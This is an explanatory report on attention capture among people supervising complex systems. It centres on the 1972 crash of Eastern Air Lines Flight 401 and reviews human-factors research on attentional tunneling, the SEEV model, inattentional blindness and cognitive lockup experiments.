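# Attention capture in fault diagnosis: how a visible fault can hide a worse failure from the people in charge

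## What attention capture is, and the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

Attention capture occurs when people supervising a complex system stay focused on a conspicuous fault while a more serious failure grows unnoticed or untreated. Most of the research on it comes from aviation, process control and medicine, but the same problem now arises for people who oversee AI systems through alerts and dashboards. Researchers have several narrower names for it, most of which imply a particular cause. To leave the cause open, this report calls the problem people are working on the *visible fault* and the worse one the *developing failure*.

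A common example of attention capture is the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 near Miami on 29 December 1972. Its crew of three spent the last minutes of the flight dealing with an indicator lamp while the aircraft descended into a marsh.

### The flight

The aircraft was a Lockheed L-1011, a three-engine wide-body airliner that had been in service with Eastern for four months. It left New York at 21:20 with 163 passengers and 13 crew. The captain, Robert Loft, had flown 29,700 hours, but only 280 on this type. A maintenance specialist from the airline sat in the observer seat on the flight deck. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what happened from the voice recorder and a new kind of flight recorder that logged dozens of quantities. The times and quotations here come from its report, *Aircraft Accident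 Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973).

On the approach to Miami, the crew lowered the landing gear. A green lamp should have lit to show that the nose gear was down and locked, but it stayed dark, even after the captain raised and lowered the gear again. At 23:34:05 the crew told the tower that they would have to circle, and the tower told them to climb to 2,000 feet. They reached that altitude a minute later. The approach controller turned them north and then gradually west, over the Everglades, where there were almost no lights on the ground. The night was clear and moonless.

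At 23:36:04 the captain told the first officer, Albert Stockstill, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. Everyone on the flight deck then turned to the lamp. According to *Lockheed Model L-1011*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's page of lessons from the accident, the flight engineer first ran a test meant to light every indicator on the flight deck. The nose-gear lamp stayed dark, which pointed to a problem with the lamp itself, and he suggested that it might be badly seated. The first officer took the lens assembly out, but it jammed when he tried to put it back.

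The crew could also check the gear from an electronics bay under the flight deck. An optical sight there showed two rods on the gear linkage, whose alignment shows whether the gear has locked. At 23:37:08 the captain told the flight engineer, Donald Repo, to go down and look.

Sixteen seconds later, the aircraft jolted slightly downward and lost 100 feet. About half a minute later, a pilot pitched the nose up and stopped the loss. The controller had just asked for a turn due west. At 23:38:34 the captain sent the flight engineer below a second time. Then the crew asked to go a little further west while they worked on the light, and the controller agreed.

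From 23:38:56, the captain and the first officer talked for more than two minutes about how the lens might have been put in the wrong way round. About 36 seconds into that conversation, power fell on two of the three engines. More reductions followed, with slight nose-down movements of the controls, and the aircraft began to descend.

At 23:40:38 a chord sounded in the cockpit for half a second, which meant that the aircraft was 250 feet away from its selected altitude. Nobody mentioned it or corrected the descent. The crew kept discussing the lens for almost another half minute.

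Shortly after 23:41 the flight engineer put his head up through the floor and reported that it was too "pitch dark" below to see anything. The sight needed a light in the wheel well, controlled by a switch on the captain's panel. The crew seem to have believed that the light came on automatically whenever the gear was down. After they discussed this, the maintenance specialist went below to help, which left the two pilots alone on the flight deck.

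The altitude readout on the approach controller's radar display now showed 900 feet. At 23:41:40 he called the flight and asked, "how are things comin' along out there?" but did not mention altitude. Four seconds later the crew replied that they would like to turn around and come back in. He told them to turn left to the south, and they began the turn.

At 23:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The captain said, "What?" The first officer asked whether they were still at two thousand, and the captain said, "Hey, what's happening here?" Five seconds later the aircraft hit the marsh in a left bank, sinking at about 3,000 feet a minute.

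The nose gear had been down and locked all along. Both bulbs in the lamp had burned out, and the NTSB found no other failure in the aircraft's structure, engines or systems before impact.

The NTSB counted 94 passengers and 5 crew killed in the crash. Two more passengers died of their injuries more than seven days later, and the regulation then in force required investigators to class those deaths as nonfatal injuries. Including them brings the total to 101, the figure in the Aviation Safety Network's database entry, *Accident Lockheed L-1011-385-1 TriStar 1 N310EA, Friday 29 December 1972*. The summary at the top of the FAA's page gives 112, but the same page later repeats the NTSB's figures, including the two later deaths, so 112 looks like a mistake.

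### The official cause, and what stayed uncertain

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the final four minutes and to detect the descent in time. It said that preoccupation with the nose-gear indication had distracted them. It also found that the captain did not make sure that a pilot was watching the aircraft's progress at all times.

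The design of the L-1011's autopilot helps explain why the aircraft started down with the autopilot on. The autopilot had two levels of engagement. In *command* mode, it flew the aircraft to the headings and other targets that the pilots selected. In *control wheel steering*, it only held the aircraft's attitude steady, and a light push on the control wheel changed that attitude. *Altitude hold* worked with either. A pilot who pushed or pulled on the wheel with about 15 pounds of force released altitude hold and dropped the pitch channel back to control wheel steering, but the engagement lever did not move and no disconnect warning appeared. The pilots' only cues were that a light on the glare shield went out and "ALT" disappeared from two small panels.

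The investigators concluded from the flight recorder that the autopilot had been in control wheel steering mode in pitch for the last 288 seconds of the flight. That period began with the small jolt at 23:37:24, at about the time the captain was telling the flight engineer to go below and look at the nose wheel. The NTSB said only that it was "conceivable" that the captain had leaned on the control wheel as he turned to speak.

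The investigators could not establish which of the L-1011's two autopilots, A or B, was on. This mattered because the two had mismatched computers on this aircraft. Autopilot A released altitude hold at 15 pounds of force on the wheel, and autopilot B at 20. With A engaged, a push of between 15 and 20 pounds would have released the hold but left the first officer's panel still showing "ALT". Other pilots testified that a first officer would normally have chosen B, in which case both panels would have shown the change correctly, so the NTSB decided that the mismatch had not been critical.

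No one knows who moved the throttles, either. The investigators ruled out the automatic throttle because power fell unevenly across the engines, as it does when someone moves the levers by hand. A pilot might have bumped them while leaning across to the lamp. The NTSB thought it more likely that one or both pilots saw the airspeed rising and deliberately reduced power, trusting the autopilot to hold altitude. If so, at least one pilot looked at the airspeed indicator during those minutes without noticing what the altimeter showed.

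A post-mortem found a tumor in the captain's skull that might have narrowed his peripheral vision, but his family and colleagues had seen no sign of it, and the NTSB decided that it had played no part in the crash.

Later summaries tend to state the cause more firmly than the investigators did. The FAA opens its page by stating that the NTSB determined the crash to be the result of an inadvertent autopilot disconnection. The official cause does not mention the autopilot, and the analysis behind it supports a nudged control wheel only as a likely explanation for how the descent began. It is much better established that nobody was watching the instruments during the descent, because any one of several would have shown it.

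### Two dark lamps

When the first officer engaged the autopilot, the pilots' work changed from flying to supervising. The supervisor of an automated system sets its targets, checks that it meets them and steps in when it does not, while the system handles moment-to-moment control. Most checks find no problem. Between checks, the supervisor relies on *alerts*, which are signals that draw attention to a condition, and especially on *alarms*, which are alerts that call for prompt action.

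How well an alert works depends partly on its *salience*, or how strongly it stands out from its surroundings. On Flight 401, the more salient fault was the less important one. If the NTSB's account of the autopilot is right, two lights on the flight deck were dark when they should have been lit. One was the green landing-gear lamp, which occupied four people. The other was the altitude-hold light, which went out silently when nobody had reason to look at it. The lights were physically about equally conspicuous, but the crew were looking for the gear lamp because no pilot lands without it. They could also take that lamp apart and fix it with their hands.

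The descent was hard to see at first because it began slowly. After the first cut in power, the aircraft took about 66 seconds to lose 250 feet, then only 94 seconds to lose the remaining 1,750. The instrument needles therefore moved least when the crew had the most room to recover. They also had no visible horizon outside.

The altitude alert should have made up for this. Lockheed's system normally responded to a 250-foot deviation with a single chord and an amber light that kept flashing. Eastern had its aircraft set up so that the light did not work below 2,500 feet. The FAA suggests this may have been to spare crews false warnings on visual approaches. Flight 401 was holding at 2,000 feet, so its crew got only the chord, which lasted half a second. AeroXplorer's *Ghost in the Machine*, a popular retelling, adds that the speaker was at the flight engineer's station, which was empty when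 the chord sounded. The NTSB did not mention this in its analysis, and it is best treated as unconfirmed.

The burned-out bulbs and the descent were related. On the NTSB's reconstruction, the captain may have released altitude hold while sending someone to check the gear. If so, work on the visible fault both started the descent and kept everyone from noticing it. The FAA says that with a light switch beside the sight in the electronics bay, the flight engineer could probably have confirmed the gear's position on his first trip below, and the pilots could have gone back to flying.

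### Capture, complacency and overload

Attention capture, the error on Flight 401, is easy to confuse with two others. In attention capture, a person's attention narrows onto one thing and stays there. *Automation complacency* is checking an automated system too little because it has usually worked, and it can happen even when a person has nothing else to do. In *overload*, the people present have more to do than they can manage, so they must leave something undone however well they set their priorities.

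One way to tell capture, complacency and overload apart is to ask what would have prevented the crash. If capture was to blame, the pilots would have checked the altimeter had the lamp been working. If complacency was to blame, they would have missed the altimeter even with a working lamp, and they needed a less reliable autopilot or less trust in the one they had. If overload was to blame, another person to share the work would have solved the problem.

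Overload is the weakest explanation for the crash. The crew had an extra person on board, good weather and an aircraft whose only fault was two failed bulbs. They answered the controller promptly each time and flew the headings he gave them. They also had four minutes in which to read an altimeter, which takes only a moment. The captain was busy helping the first officer and directing the search below at the same time, but the NTSB attributed this to how he had divided the work. He had engaged the autopilot to reduce the workload but had assigned nobody to monitor it.

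The evidence for complacency is stronger. The FAA holds that the crew assumed the autopilot was controlling altitude, heading and airspeed. The first officer's question five seconds before the crash, whether they were still at 2,000 feet, fits that assumption well. At the public hearing, pilots testified that they had come to depend on the autopilot more than its designers had expected. Eastern's crews had covered control wheel steering, one of the autopilot's modes, in training, but the airline did not allow them to fly in it, so they had little feel for how light a touch would change the aircraft's attitude.

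Yet complacency alone does not explain some signs of capture. The pilots reacted to the altitude twice after the autopilot went on, each time just after a heading instruction. They corrected the first 100-foot loss as they turned west. Eighteen seconds after the controller cleared the turn to the south, the first officer remarked that they had done something to the altitude. To set a new heading, a pilot has to look at the autopilot controls and briefly leave the lamp alone. No new heading came in the four minutes between those turns, and the aircraft lost more than half its height without the crew noticing. Two instances prove little, but they suggest that the crew could read their instruments perfectly well once something drew their attention from the lamp.

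Trust in the autopilot probably made it seem safe to stop monitoring the flight, and the lamp then drew everyone's attention. Experimental work supports this link between complacency and attention capture. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This fits a pilot handling a jammed lamp lens while the autopilot flies. In *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (2005), Christopher Wickens reviewed the evidence on *attentional tunneling*, which is keeping attention on one display, task or hypothesis for longer than is justified given the consequences of neglecting the others. He listed complacency about automation among its causes, along with managing faults and certain kinds of compelling display. Distinguishing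 capture from complacency is therefore useful for choosing remedies, but the same accident can involve both.

### Four accounts of why it happens

Researchers give four main explanations of what happens to a crew's awareness of a developing failure while the crew focuses on a visible fault.

Some hold that people concentrate so hard on the visible fault that they don't perceive the developing failure at all, even when its signals are in plain sight or hearing. Others hold that people notice the failure but put off dealing with it until they have finished the first job. This tendency is known as cognitive lockup, and SKYbrary's aviation-safety encyclopedia entry *Cognitive Lockup* (2024) illustrates it with the crash of Flight 401. A third view is that people see the new evidence but explain it away because they have already settled on a diagnosis. Still others blame alarm systems that make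 the important signal hard to find, and add that anyone who knows the outcome will overestimate how easy it was to find.

Flight 401 is relevant to each of them. The crew's silence after the chord fits a failure of perception, and the NTSB found that they had not heard the chord. The disabled amber light is clearly a matter of alarm design.

The best example of explaining evidence away is that of the air traffic controller, who was not thinking about the lamp. His display showed the aircraft at 900 feet when it should have been at 2,000. He attributed this to the radar equipment, which was fairly new and could show a false altitude for up to three sweeps. When the crew sounded untroubled, he took that as confirmation and went back to the five other flights in his care. His rules did not require him to warn the crew. His inference was reasonable given his past experience, but it meant the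 crew did not get the last outside warning they might have had.

Postponement has the least support here. The crew could have postponed dealing with the descent only if they had noticed it, and the NTSB reported no word from them about it until the first officer's remark seven seconds before impact. The accident illustrates people absorbed in one task, but it is doubtful evidence that they were reluctant to switch to another they knew about.

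Each of these accounts leads to a different remedy. If people fail to perceive the second failure, its signal should be made stronger, longer or different in kind, as the NTSB proposed when it recommended that Eastern's amber light flash at all altitudes. If people perceive the failure but postpone dealing with it, a louder alert will only repeat what they know. They need practice in dropping a half-finished job, and *Why pilots sometimes persist when it's safer to stop* (Cambridge University Press) proposes such training, along with displays that make a shrinking safety margin visible. If the problem is a wrong diagnosis, people may interpret any further signals to fit it, so it helps more to bring in someone who does not share the diagnosis, or to ask a question with a checkable answer. The controller would have done better to ask the crew for their altitude than to ask how things were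 going. If the alarm system is at fault, training people will do little until someone redesigns it.

The changes recommended in 1973 did not depend on choosing between theories of the accident. The NTSB asked for a light switch beside the optical sight, for the amber light, and for a study of how controllers might help when they see a large deviation in altitude. Airlines later began training crews to divide up their work, and this accident was one of the main arguments for doing so. Pilots usually express the lesson as a rule about roles. James Albright, who writes about accidents for other pilots, says that crews should fly the airplane first, and that everyone should acknowledge an altitude alert and one person should be assigned to deal with it. That is good advice under almost any theory of the accident, but it assumes that somebody has heard the alert.

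The recordings cannot show whether anybody on Flight 401 heard the chord. The NTSB based its finding on the fact that the crew neither commented nor made a correction. The recordings would have been the same if the crew had heard the chord, taken it for one more noise in a busy cockpit and gone on working on the lens. To distinguish this from not hearing it at all, an investigator has to ask the people involved what they noticed or track where they were looking, which is possible in a simulator.

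## First account: the second failure is not perceived

The simplest explanation of attention capture is that people working on a visible fault do not perceive the developing failure. The altimeter is in front of them, or an alarm sounds, but they do not notice it, so they never have to choose which problem to handle first. Christopher Wickens, whose work on attentional tunneling came up in connection with Flight 401, is the best-known proponent of this view. Frédéric Dehais, who studies pilots at the aerospace institute ISAE-SUPAERO in Toulouse, has applied it to alarms.

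### What counts as tunneling

*A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016) quotes Wickens's definition, under which attention is tunneled only if it stays in one place for "longer than optimal". Concentration is not an error in itself. A pilot who studies an engine gauge for twenty seconds in level flight at 30,000 feet probably does no harm, but doing the same at 500 feet could be fatal. To call an episode tunneling, a researcher needs some idea of how often a sensible person would have looked elsewhere.

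The definition also covers more than failures of perception. Someone stuck on a goal or a hypothesis may see the second failure and still not act on it. The perceptual account is correct only if attention to one source keeps people from perceiving signals from other sources.

Wickens lists four conditions that produce tunneling. The first is the location of a head-up display, which projects flight data onto glass in front of the pilot, who can read it while looking ahead. In 1980 Fischer, Haines and Price found that pilots using one were more likely to miss an unexpected obstruction on the runway, but they ran no statistical test. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) reports that a later analysis of many such studies confirmed the effect for very rare events, even though the displays helped with most other tasks.

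The finding is surprising because the display and the runway lie in the same line of sight. McCann, Foyle and Johnston (1993), in *Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays*, tested the idea that people cannot attend to the display and the world beyond it at the same time. Jarmasz, Herdman and Johannsdottir (2005), in *Object-Based Attention and Cognitive Tunneling*, discuss a possible reason. The visual system may group the display's symbols into one object, which people then attend to separately from the scene behind it.

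The second condition is a compelling three-dimensional display. A *highway in the sky* draws the planned route as a tunnel of boxes over a picture of the terrain, and the pilot steers through them. *Executive Control*, a textbook chapter on switching between tasks, describes pilots who flew with such a display and sometimes missed critical events that appeared outside the window but not on the display. Pilots with conventional instruments noticed these events. Wickens and colleagues pooled several simulator studies and found that pilots missed 55% of highly surprising outside events with the highway and 33% without it.

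The third condition, fault management, is the closest to attention capture. Pilots learn a fixed order of priorities: fly the aircraft, navigate, communicate, then manage the aircraft's systems. Wickens and Dehais (2019), in *Expertise in Aviation*, give the example of a pilot who neglects altitude or airspeed while troubleshooting an engine failure. They think the order should be flexible, since an overheating engine can deserve attention before navigation does. Pilots therefore have to move some faults up the order while still putting flying first.

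The last condition is complacency about automation. If the autopilot has always held altitude, a pilot has little reason to expect the altimeter reading to change.

### Where people look: the SEEV model

Wickens and his collaborators turned these ideas into a model of where people direct their eyes. They called it SEEV, after salience, effort, expectancy and value. As Wickens and colleagues describe it, each place a person might look has a score, which is the sum of the four influences with a weight on each. In symbols:

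A = sS − fF + xX + vV

A is how strongly a place attracts attention. The capital letters on the right stand for properties of the place, and the small letters are weights that set how much each property counts.

Salience (S) comes mainly from contrast with the background. Effort (F) is the work of moving attention to a place. It grows with distance and carries a minus sign because it discourages looking. Expectancy (X) is how likely the person thinks something is to happen there, so instruments that change often attract more looks than steady ones. Value (V) is the priority of the task multiplied by the place's relevance to it.

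Suppose a warning light is flashing close to where a pilot is already looking, while the autopilot is supposed to be holding altitude. The ratings below are illustrative, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is 1. Multiplying priority by relevance gives the light a value of 0.5 (0.5 × 1.0) and the altimeter a value of 0.9 (1.0 × 0.9).

| | Warning light | Steady altimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 0.9 | 0.1 |
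| Effort (subtracted) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Expectancy | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The light scores twice as high as the altimeter, although the altimeter matters nearly twice as much. *Executive Control* classes salience and effort as nuisance factors because they are unrelated to importance. Without them, the altimeter would score 1.0 and the light 0.8. Complacency lowers the altimeter's expectancy. A pilot who distrusted the autopilot might rate that expectancy at 0.6, which would raise the altimeter's total to 1.3, still below the light's.

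The model predicts ordinary scanning well. It accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how pilots divided their looking time between areas in three studies of light aircraft, and 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator.

Wickens and colleagues extended the SEEV model to predict how often pilots will miss an unexpected event. In the extended version, N-SEEV, a simulated eye moves around the cockpit twice a second, and the event counts as missed if the eye does not land on it within 7.5 seconds. The researchers repeat each run 1,000 times to get a miss rate. For very surprising events outside the window, the predicted miss rate was 52% when a lone pilot had to watch a display of nearby traffic, and 83% when he also had to deal with an engine failure.

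That second figure comes from simulated runs with no human pilots, so it does not measure attention capture. The researchers assumed that a fault narrows attention, so they represented the engine failure by narrowing the simulated pilot's field of view and used the model to calculate the effect.

Their treatment of the highway in the sky has the same weakness. SEEV has no term for how absorbing a task is, so they raised the display's value and expectancy to the maximum. This reproduced the misses quite well, but it does not explain why the display is absorbing or predict which other displays will be. The missing term also makes Flight 401 hard to explain with SEEV. The gear lamp was dark and had little physical salience, and it held the crew's attention because of the job they had taken on.

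### An experiment with forty pilots

An experiment meant to show tunneling on a compelling display found the opposite. In *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, Iani and Wickens (2007) had forty instrument-rated pilots each fly three curved approaches in a simulator with a *synthetic-vision display*, a computer-drawn picture of the terrain ahead. The pilots averaged 22 years of age and 430 flying hours. Half had a highway in the sky on top of the picture. The other half, the baseline group, got the same guidance as written headings and altitudes on a separate panel.

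The first two approaches were practice. Four minutes into the third, a storm on a small map in the corner of the display changed direction. About 45 seconds later, the pilots had to choose between a short path to the runway and a longer detour. For half the pilots, the storm was severe and now threatened the short path. For the rest, it was milder and would not cross their path. Half the pilots in each group heard a weather warning from air traffic control. The instructions stressed fuel and punctuality, which gave everyone a reason to take the short path.

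In their 2004 technical report on the experiment, Iani and Wickens reasoned that if the highway was highly engaging, pilots flying with it should notice the storm less often and make riskier choices. After the flight, they asked the pilots whether they had noticed the change.

| Pilots who reported noticing the change | Map only | Map and spoken warning |
|---|---|---|
| With the highway | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
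| Without the highway | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Of the 40 pilots, 24 missed it. But 60% of the pilots with the highway noticed, compared with 20% of those without. The highway pilots also flew less accurately just after the change when the storm was severe, which suggests they had turned some of their attention to it.

The severity of the storm did not affect how many pilots noticed it. It affected their choice of path only when the controller had given a spoken warning. This suggests that a problem's importance is not enough to make people attend to it, since they first need some sign that it exists. Without the warning, 75% of pilots stayed on the short path, compared with 45% of those who heard it.

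Iani and Wickens think that the highway made flying so much easier that it freed attention for the map. Pilots who had it strayed from the route by an average of 15 meters, compared with 203 meters for pilots without it. Iani and Wickens also point out that watching the weather was part of the job, and that the storm was on a cockpit display. In the studies that found tunneling, the event was a complete surprise and visible only through the window.

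Each combination of conditions had only five pilots, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The experiment also measured what pilots remembered after the flight, and a pilot may notice something and then forget it. The experiment did not include a fault. The pilots' main task was flying, which should come first anyway, so the result is evidence against the idea that absorbing displays always cause tunneling, but we can infer little from it about people who are busy with a repair.

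The experiment also shows a problem with the word "compelling". Iani and Wickens warn that researchers can reason in a circle, calling a task compelling because it resists interruption and then saying it resists interruption because it is compelling. To avoid this, they decided which displays were compelling before the experiment, and the prediction failed. Difficulty is a further complication, because a person may neglect other things when a task is hard as well as when it is absorbing. *A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects* (2025), a dissertation, compares the two.

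### Gorillas and alarms

SEEV mostly concerns where people look, but people can also look straight at something and not see it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in 1999, viewers watched a film of people passing basketballs and counted one team's passes. Partway through, someone in a gorilla suit walked among the players in full view. When asked afterwards, about half the viewers said they had not noticed it.

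The gorilla is an imperfect stand-in for an altimeter because it had nothing to do with the viewers' task, whereas a pilot is supposed to watch altitude. Still, the experiment shows that people can miss a large, central object that is visible for several seconds.

A demanding visual task can also make people miss sounds, an effect called inattentional deafness. Begault and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Macdonald and Lavie in which people heard an unexpected sound played after a series of visual tasks. They missed it more often when the tasks had been harder to take in. In 2015 Raveh and Lavie found much the same even when people expected the sound, so surprise cannot be the whole explanation.

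Whether a hard task keeps people from noticing other things seems to depend on the kind of difficulty, not just the amount of work. In Nilli Lavie's theory, a task that demands a lot of perception leaves less perceptual capacity for anything else, while a task that loads memory makes it harder to shut out distractions. If she is right, a pilot peering at a jammed lens should be more likely to miss an alarm than one trying to remember a clearance. However, the theory mostly concerns irrelevant distractions, so it may not apply to an alarm, which people want to hear.

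Dehais and colleagues tested pilots' responses to alarms in a flight simulator in 2014. General aviation pilots made two landings, and an alarm sounded during each. On one landing, they also faced wind shear, a sudden change of wind that is especially dangerous near the ground. Every pilot noticed the alarm when nothing else was wrong, but in the wind shear a substantial minority neither reported it nor reacted properly.

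This is better evidence about cockpits than the gorilla film, because the alarm mattered and the same pilots could clearly hear it. It also resembles attention capture more closely than the weather experiment, because the pilots were already dealing with an emergency when the alarm sounded. But wind shear close to the ground deserves a pilot's full attention, unlike a burned-out lamp. Some pilots may also have heard the alarm and put it aside, or forgotten it by the time anyone asked.

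### Telling "did not look" from "did not register"

Eye tracking can answer part of this question. A camera records where a person's eyes point, which shows whether they looked at the instrument after it changed. If they didn't, a better scanning habit or a better-placed instrument might help. If they did look but later knew nothing of the change, then looking was not enough.

Eye tracking is an imperfect measure of what people notice. People can notice a flash or movement at the edge of vision without turning their eyes to it, and they can look at something without noticing it. With a head-up display, the same gaze takes in both the symbols and the runway, so eye tracking cannot easily show which of them has the pilot's attention. N-SEEV counts a simulated pilot as having noticed an event if the pilot's eyes reach it in time, so it cannot reproduce cases where viewers look at the gorilla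 and miss it.

For sounds, researchers record brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. A small voltage change appears about a tenth of a second after a sound begins, as the auditory system responds. A later change, at about three tenths of a second, usually appears when a person has noticed a sound that matters to the task. If the early response is normal and the later one is missing, the brain probably processed the sound without the person becoming aware of it. If both are weak, the loss began at an earlier stage of processing. A person who shows both responses but does nothing probably heard the alarm, so another account has to explain the inaction.

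These signals are so faint that researchers usually have to average them over many repetitions, but an alarm can truly surprise a person only once or twice. Begault and colleagues describe this as a general obstacle in the field, and their own experiment did not rely on surprise. Sixteen people memorized sequences of colors or numbers on a touchpad while listening for a call sign in a stream of spoken numbers. The researchers gave them feedback only on the memory task, to encourage them to neglect the listening. This method yields many more observations per person, but participants know that call signs are coming and have a reason to care less about them, unlike a pilot who has never heard a particular alarm outside training.

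### From the simulator to the accident

The main objection to this account is that tunneling in a laboratory may not be what happens in accidents. Wickens's 2005 paper reviews the statistical and methodological problems of applying laboratory findings to accidents, and the 2009 work shows roughly how large those problems are.

All its data came from simulators. Wickens and colleagues had intended to include accident reports from the NTSB, but in nearly all the relevant cases the pilots eventually detected the problem, and the flight recorders rarely showed when. Many of the simulator studies were small, so the researchers pooled their results and accepted a looser standard of statistical significance, 10% instead of the usual 5%. Some comparisons were confounded. For example, studies with completely surprising events more often used a highway in the sky, which makes it harder to say how much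 of the effect came from surprise. The researchers admit they had no firm basis for the 7.5-second limit except that it fitted the data best.

The difficulty with the accident reports goes beyond record keeping. If pilots usually notice in the end, we need to explain why they notice so late, and a miss rate is a poor measure of that. On Flight 401, the first officer noticed the altitude seven seconds before impact. He would count as a miss under the model's time limit, but the important fact is how late he noticed.

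Wickens and colleagues reply that pilots have missed very unexpected events in real mishaps, which they say shows that the experiments are at least somewhat representative. These mishaps do show that people miss vital signals outside the laboratory, but they cannot show that narrowed attention was the reason. The Everglades crash is one of their examples, and its recordings do not establish whether anyone heard the chord.

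This account has somewhat better support from a 1996 study by Jones and Endsley, which examined cases where people in aviation had lost track of their situation. Most of the breakdowns occurred in perception, before interpretation. This favors the claim that failures go unperceived, though people can miss a signal for many reasons besides tunneling, such as the signal being too faint or in the wrong place.

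Simulator experiments may also understate the problem. Pilots in an experiment know they are in a study and may well suspect that something will go wrong. In the pooled data, they missed events outside the window much more often when the event was the first surprise of the session than when it followed another. An airline pilot may go years without a serious failure, and on most flights has even less reason to expect one than a pilot in an experiment.

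## Second account: the second failure is noticed but postponed

The term "cognitive lockup" comes from a 1989 study by Moray and Rotenberg and refers to the habit of finishing one job before turning to a more urgent one. On this account, people choose the wrong job to do first, so the evidence has to show that they knew they had a choice.

Papers on lockup often open with the crash of Flight 401, although it is a poor example of postponement. In the review *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*, Singh (2025) suggests that the crash is better described as distraction. Simulators provide better evidence because an experimenter can choose when to start a second fault and record what people do about it.

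### Two faults at once

Moray and Rotenberg asked people to supervise a simulated thermal-hydraulic plant with four subsystems, and studied their eye movements and control actions. In one scenario, a single fault occurred. In another, a second fault began in a different subsystem before anyone could have dealt with the first. *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering* (Mioch, Looije and Neerincx, 2010) reports that participants turned their attention to the second fault much later than to the first. Moray and Rotenberg thought this was because people can process only so much information at once.

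The delay in looking at a faulty subsystem does not alone show which account is right. People may not have known about the fault, as the first account holds, or they may have known and decided to wait.

In *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making* (Kerstholt, Passenier and colleagues, 1996), participants supervised four subsystems of a ship. When one deviated from normal, they had to request more information and find the cause before they could correct it. If another subsystem failed in the meantime, they could stabilize it to gain more time for the diagnosis. Most did not stabilize it and instead worked through the faults one after another.

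Leaving the second fault alone is stronger evidence of postponement than looking at it late, because participants could stabilize the second subsystem without giving up on the first. But they also neglected to monitor the rest of the ship while diagnosing a fault, so some may have left the second fault alone because they had not seen it.

### Detected, then left to burn

In *Sticking to plans*, his 2004 doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Meij asked whether lockup comes from limited mental capacity or from a bias in deciding when to switch tasks. He had people fight fires on a simulated ship. Schreuder and Mioch, who later used a similar task, explain in *The effect of time pressure and task completion* (2011) that participants first clicked on a fire to show that they had detected it, and then chose a treatment. The click allowed researchers to distinguish between noticing a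 fire and acting on it.

Participants noticed the second fire but did not fight it until they had put out the first. This is the clearest evidence for the second account, because they knew about the problem they were putting off.

Meij then tested the capacity explanation. If people fail to switch because the first problem uses up their mental resources, a harder problem should make lockup worse. He made the diagnosis more difficult and varied whether the second fire appeared during it or after it. The harder diagnosis neither increased lockup nor delayed detection of the second fire. He also found no support for the idea that people stayed with the first problem because they were too optimistic about what would happen.

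Lockup fell considerably when switching was obviously worthwhile, but some remained. People would leave the first fire only when they had disproportionately little to lose by switching. Meij took this as evidence of a bias.

He looked for the source of lockup in how much people had already invested in a task and how close they were to finishing it. As Schreuder and Mioch report his results, people who had invested a lot tended to stay if they were nearly done and to leave if they still had far to go. The second result counts against the idea, favored by Singh and others, that people persist because they do not want to waste past effort, since past effort alone should have kept both groups at work. Mioch and colleagues summarize the thesis more simply, as showing that investment increases lockup, and do not mention that people with far to go tended to leave.

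### A fire that is nearly out

Meij suspected that high investment made people feel short of time, but he had not varied time pressure directly. Schreuder and Mioch varied it at TNO, the Dutch institute for applied research. They recruited 46 people, mostly students and TNO staff, trained them for about 15 minutes and promised 20 euros to the highest scorer.

Each fire was either normal or urgent, and the two types had different symbols. To choose the right treatment, participants asked up to four yes-or-no questions about the fire. After each question, the controls froze for four seconds if the fire was normal and one second if it was urgent. Participants gained 1 point if they saved a normal fire and lost 1 point if they did not. For an urgent fire, they gained or lost 3 points.

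In the test scenarios, an urgent fire broke out while the participant was working on a normal one. It came either after the first of the normal fire's four questions, when that job was about 25% complete, or after the third, when it was 75% complete. The researchers also varied the time allowed for the normal fire. Participants had 55 seconds in the relaxed condition, at least twice what they needed, and 20 or 25 seconds in the hurried condition, where the job took at least 88% of the time allowed. Each participant saw every combination twice, among 17 other scenarios that disguised the pattern.

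| When the urgent fire appeared | First job 25% complete | First job 75% complete |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which people finished the first fire first | 11% | 43% |
| Average time to switch to the urgent fire | 4.1 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Both differences were statistically significant. Time pressure had no detectable effect on either measure, alone or in combination with completion. By comparison, people took 1.1 seconds on average to start on the first fire of a scenario.

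The percentages probably exaggerate the effect of being nearly done. In pilot runs, each extra question added about four seconds to the job, so a participant with one question left could finish soon after the urgent fire appeared. Anyone slow to react could therefore have finished the job before switching, without choosing to. An equally slow participant with three-quarters of the job left would still have been working. The switching times are less open to this objection, and they also show a smaller effect.

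Practice helped. On the second attempt at each combination, people finished the normal fire first in 21% of scenarios, down from 34%, and switched in 4.1 seconds instead of 5.8. Schreuder and Mioch think people learned from watching urgent fires burn down. However, the effect of completion was still there on the second attempt.

### What the points rewarded

Whether finishing first was an error depends on how its score compares with that of switching at once. In the hurried condition with the first job 75% complete, participants who switched at once could save the urgent fire but lost the normal one, for a total of 3 − 1 = 2 points. Those who finished first saved the normal fire but lost the urgent one, for a total of 1 − 3 = −2 points, which was four points worse.

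The participants could not know this. The screen showed a countdown for the first fire but none for the second, and the researchers had secretly set the second deadline too short for anyone to save both fires in that order. As far as participants could tell, finishing first might earn 1 + 3 = 4 points. If p is the chance they gave themselves of still saving the urgent fire, the average score they could expect from finishing first was

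1 + 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 2

This is more than 2 whenever p is above two-thirds. A confident participant could reasonably have chosen to finish the first fire. The prize went only to the top scorer, which gave people another reason to gamble.

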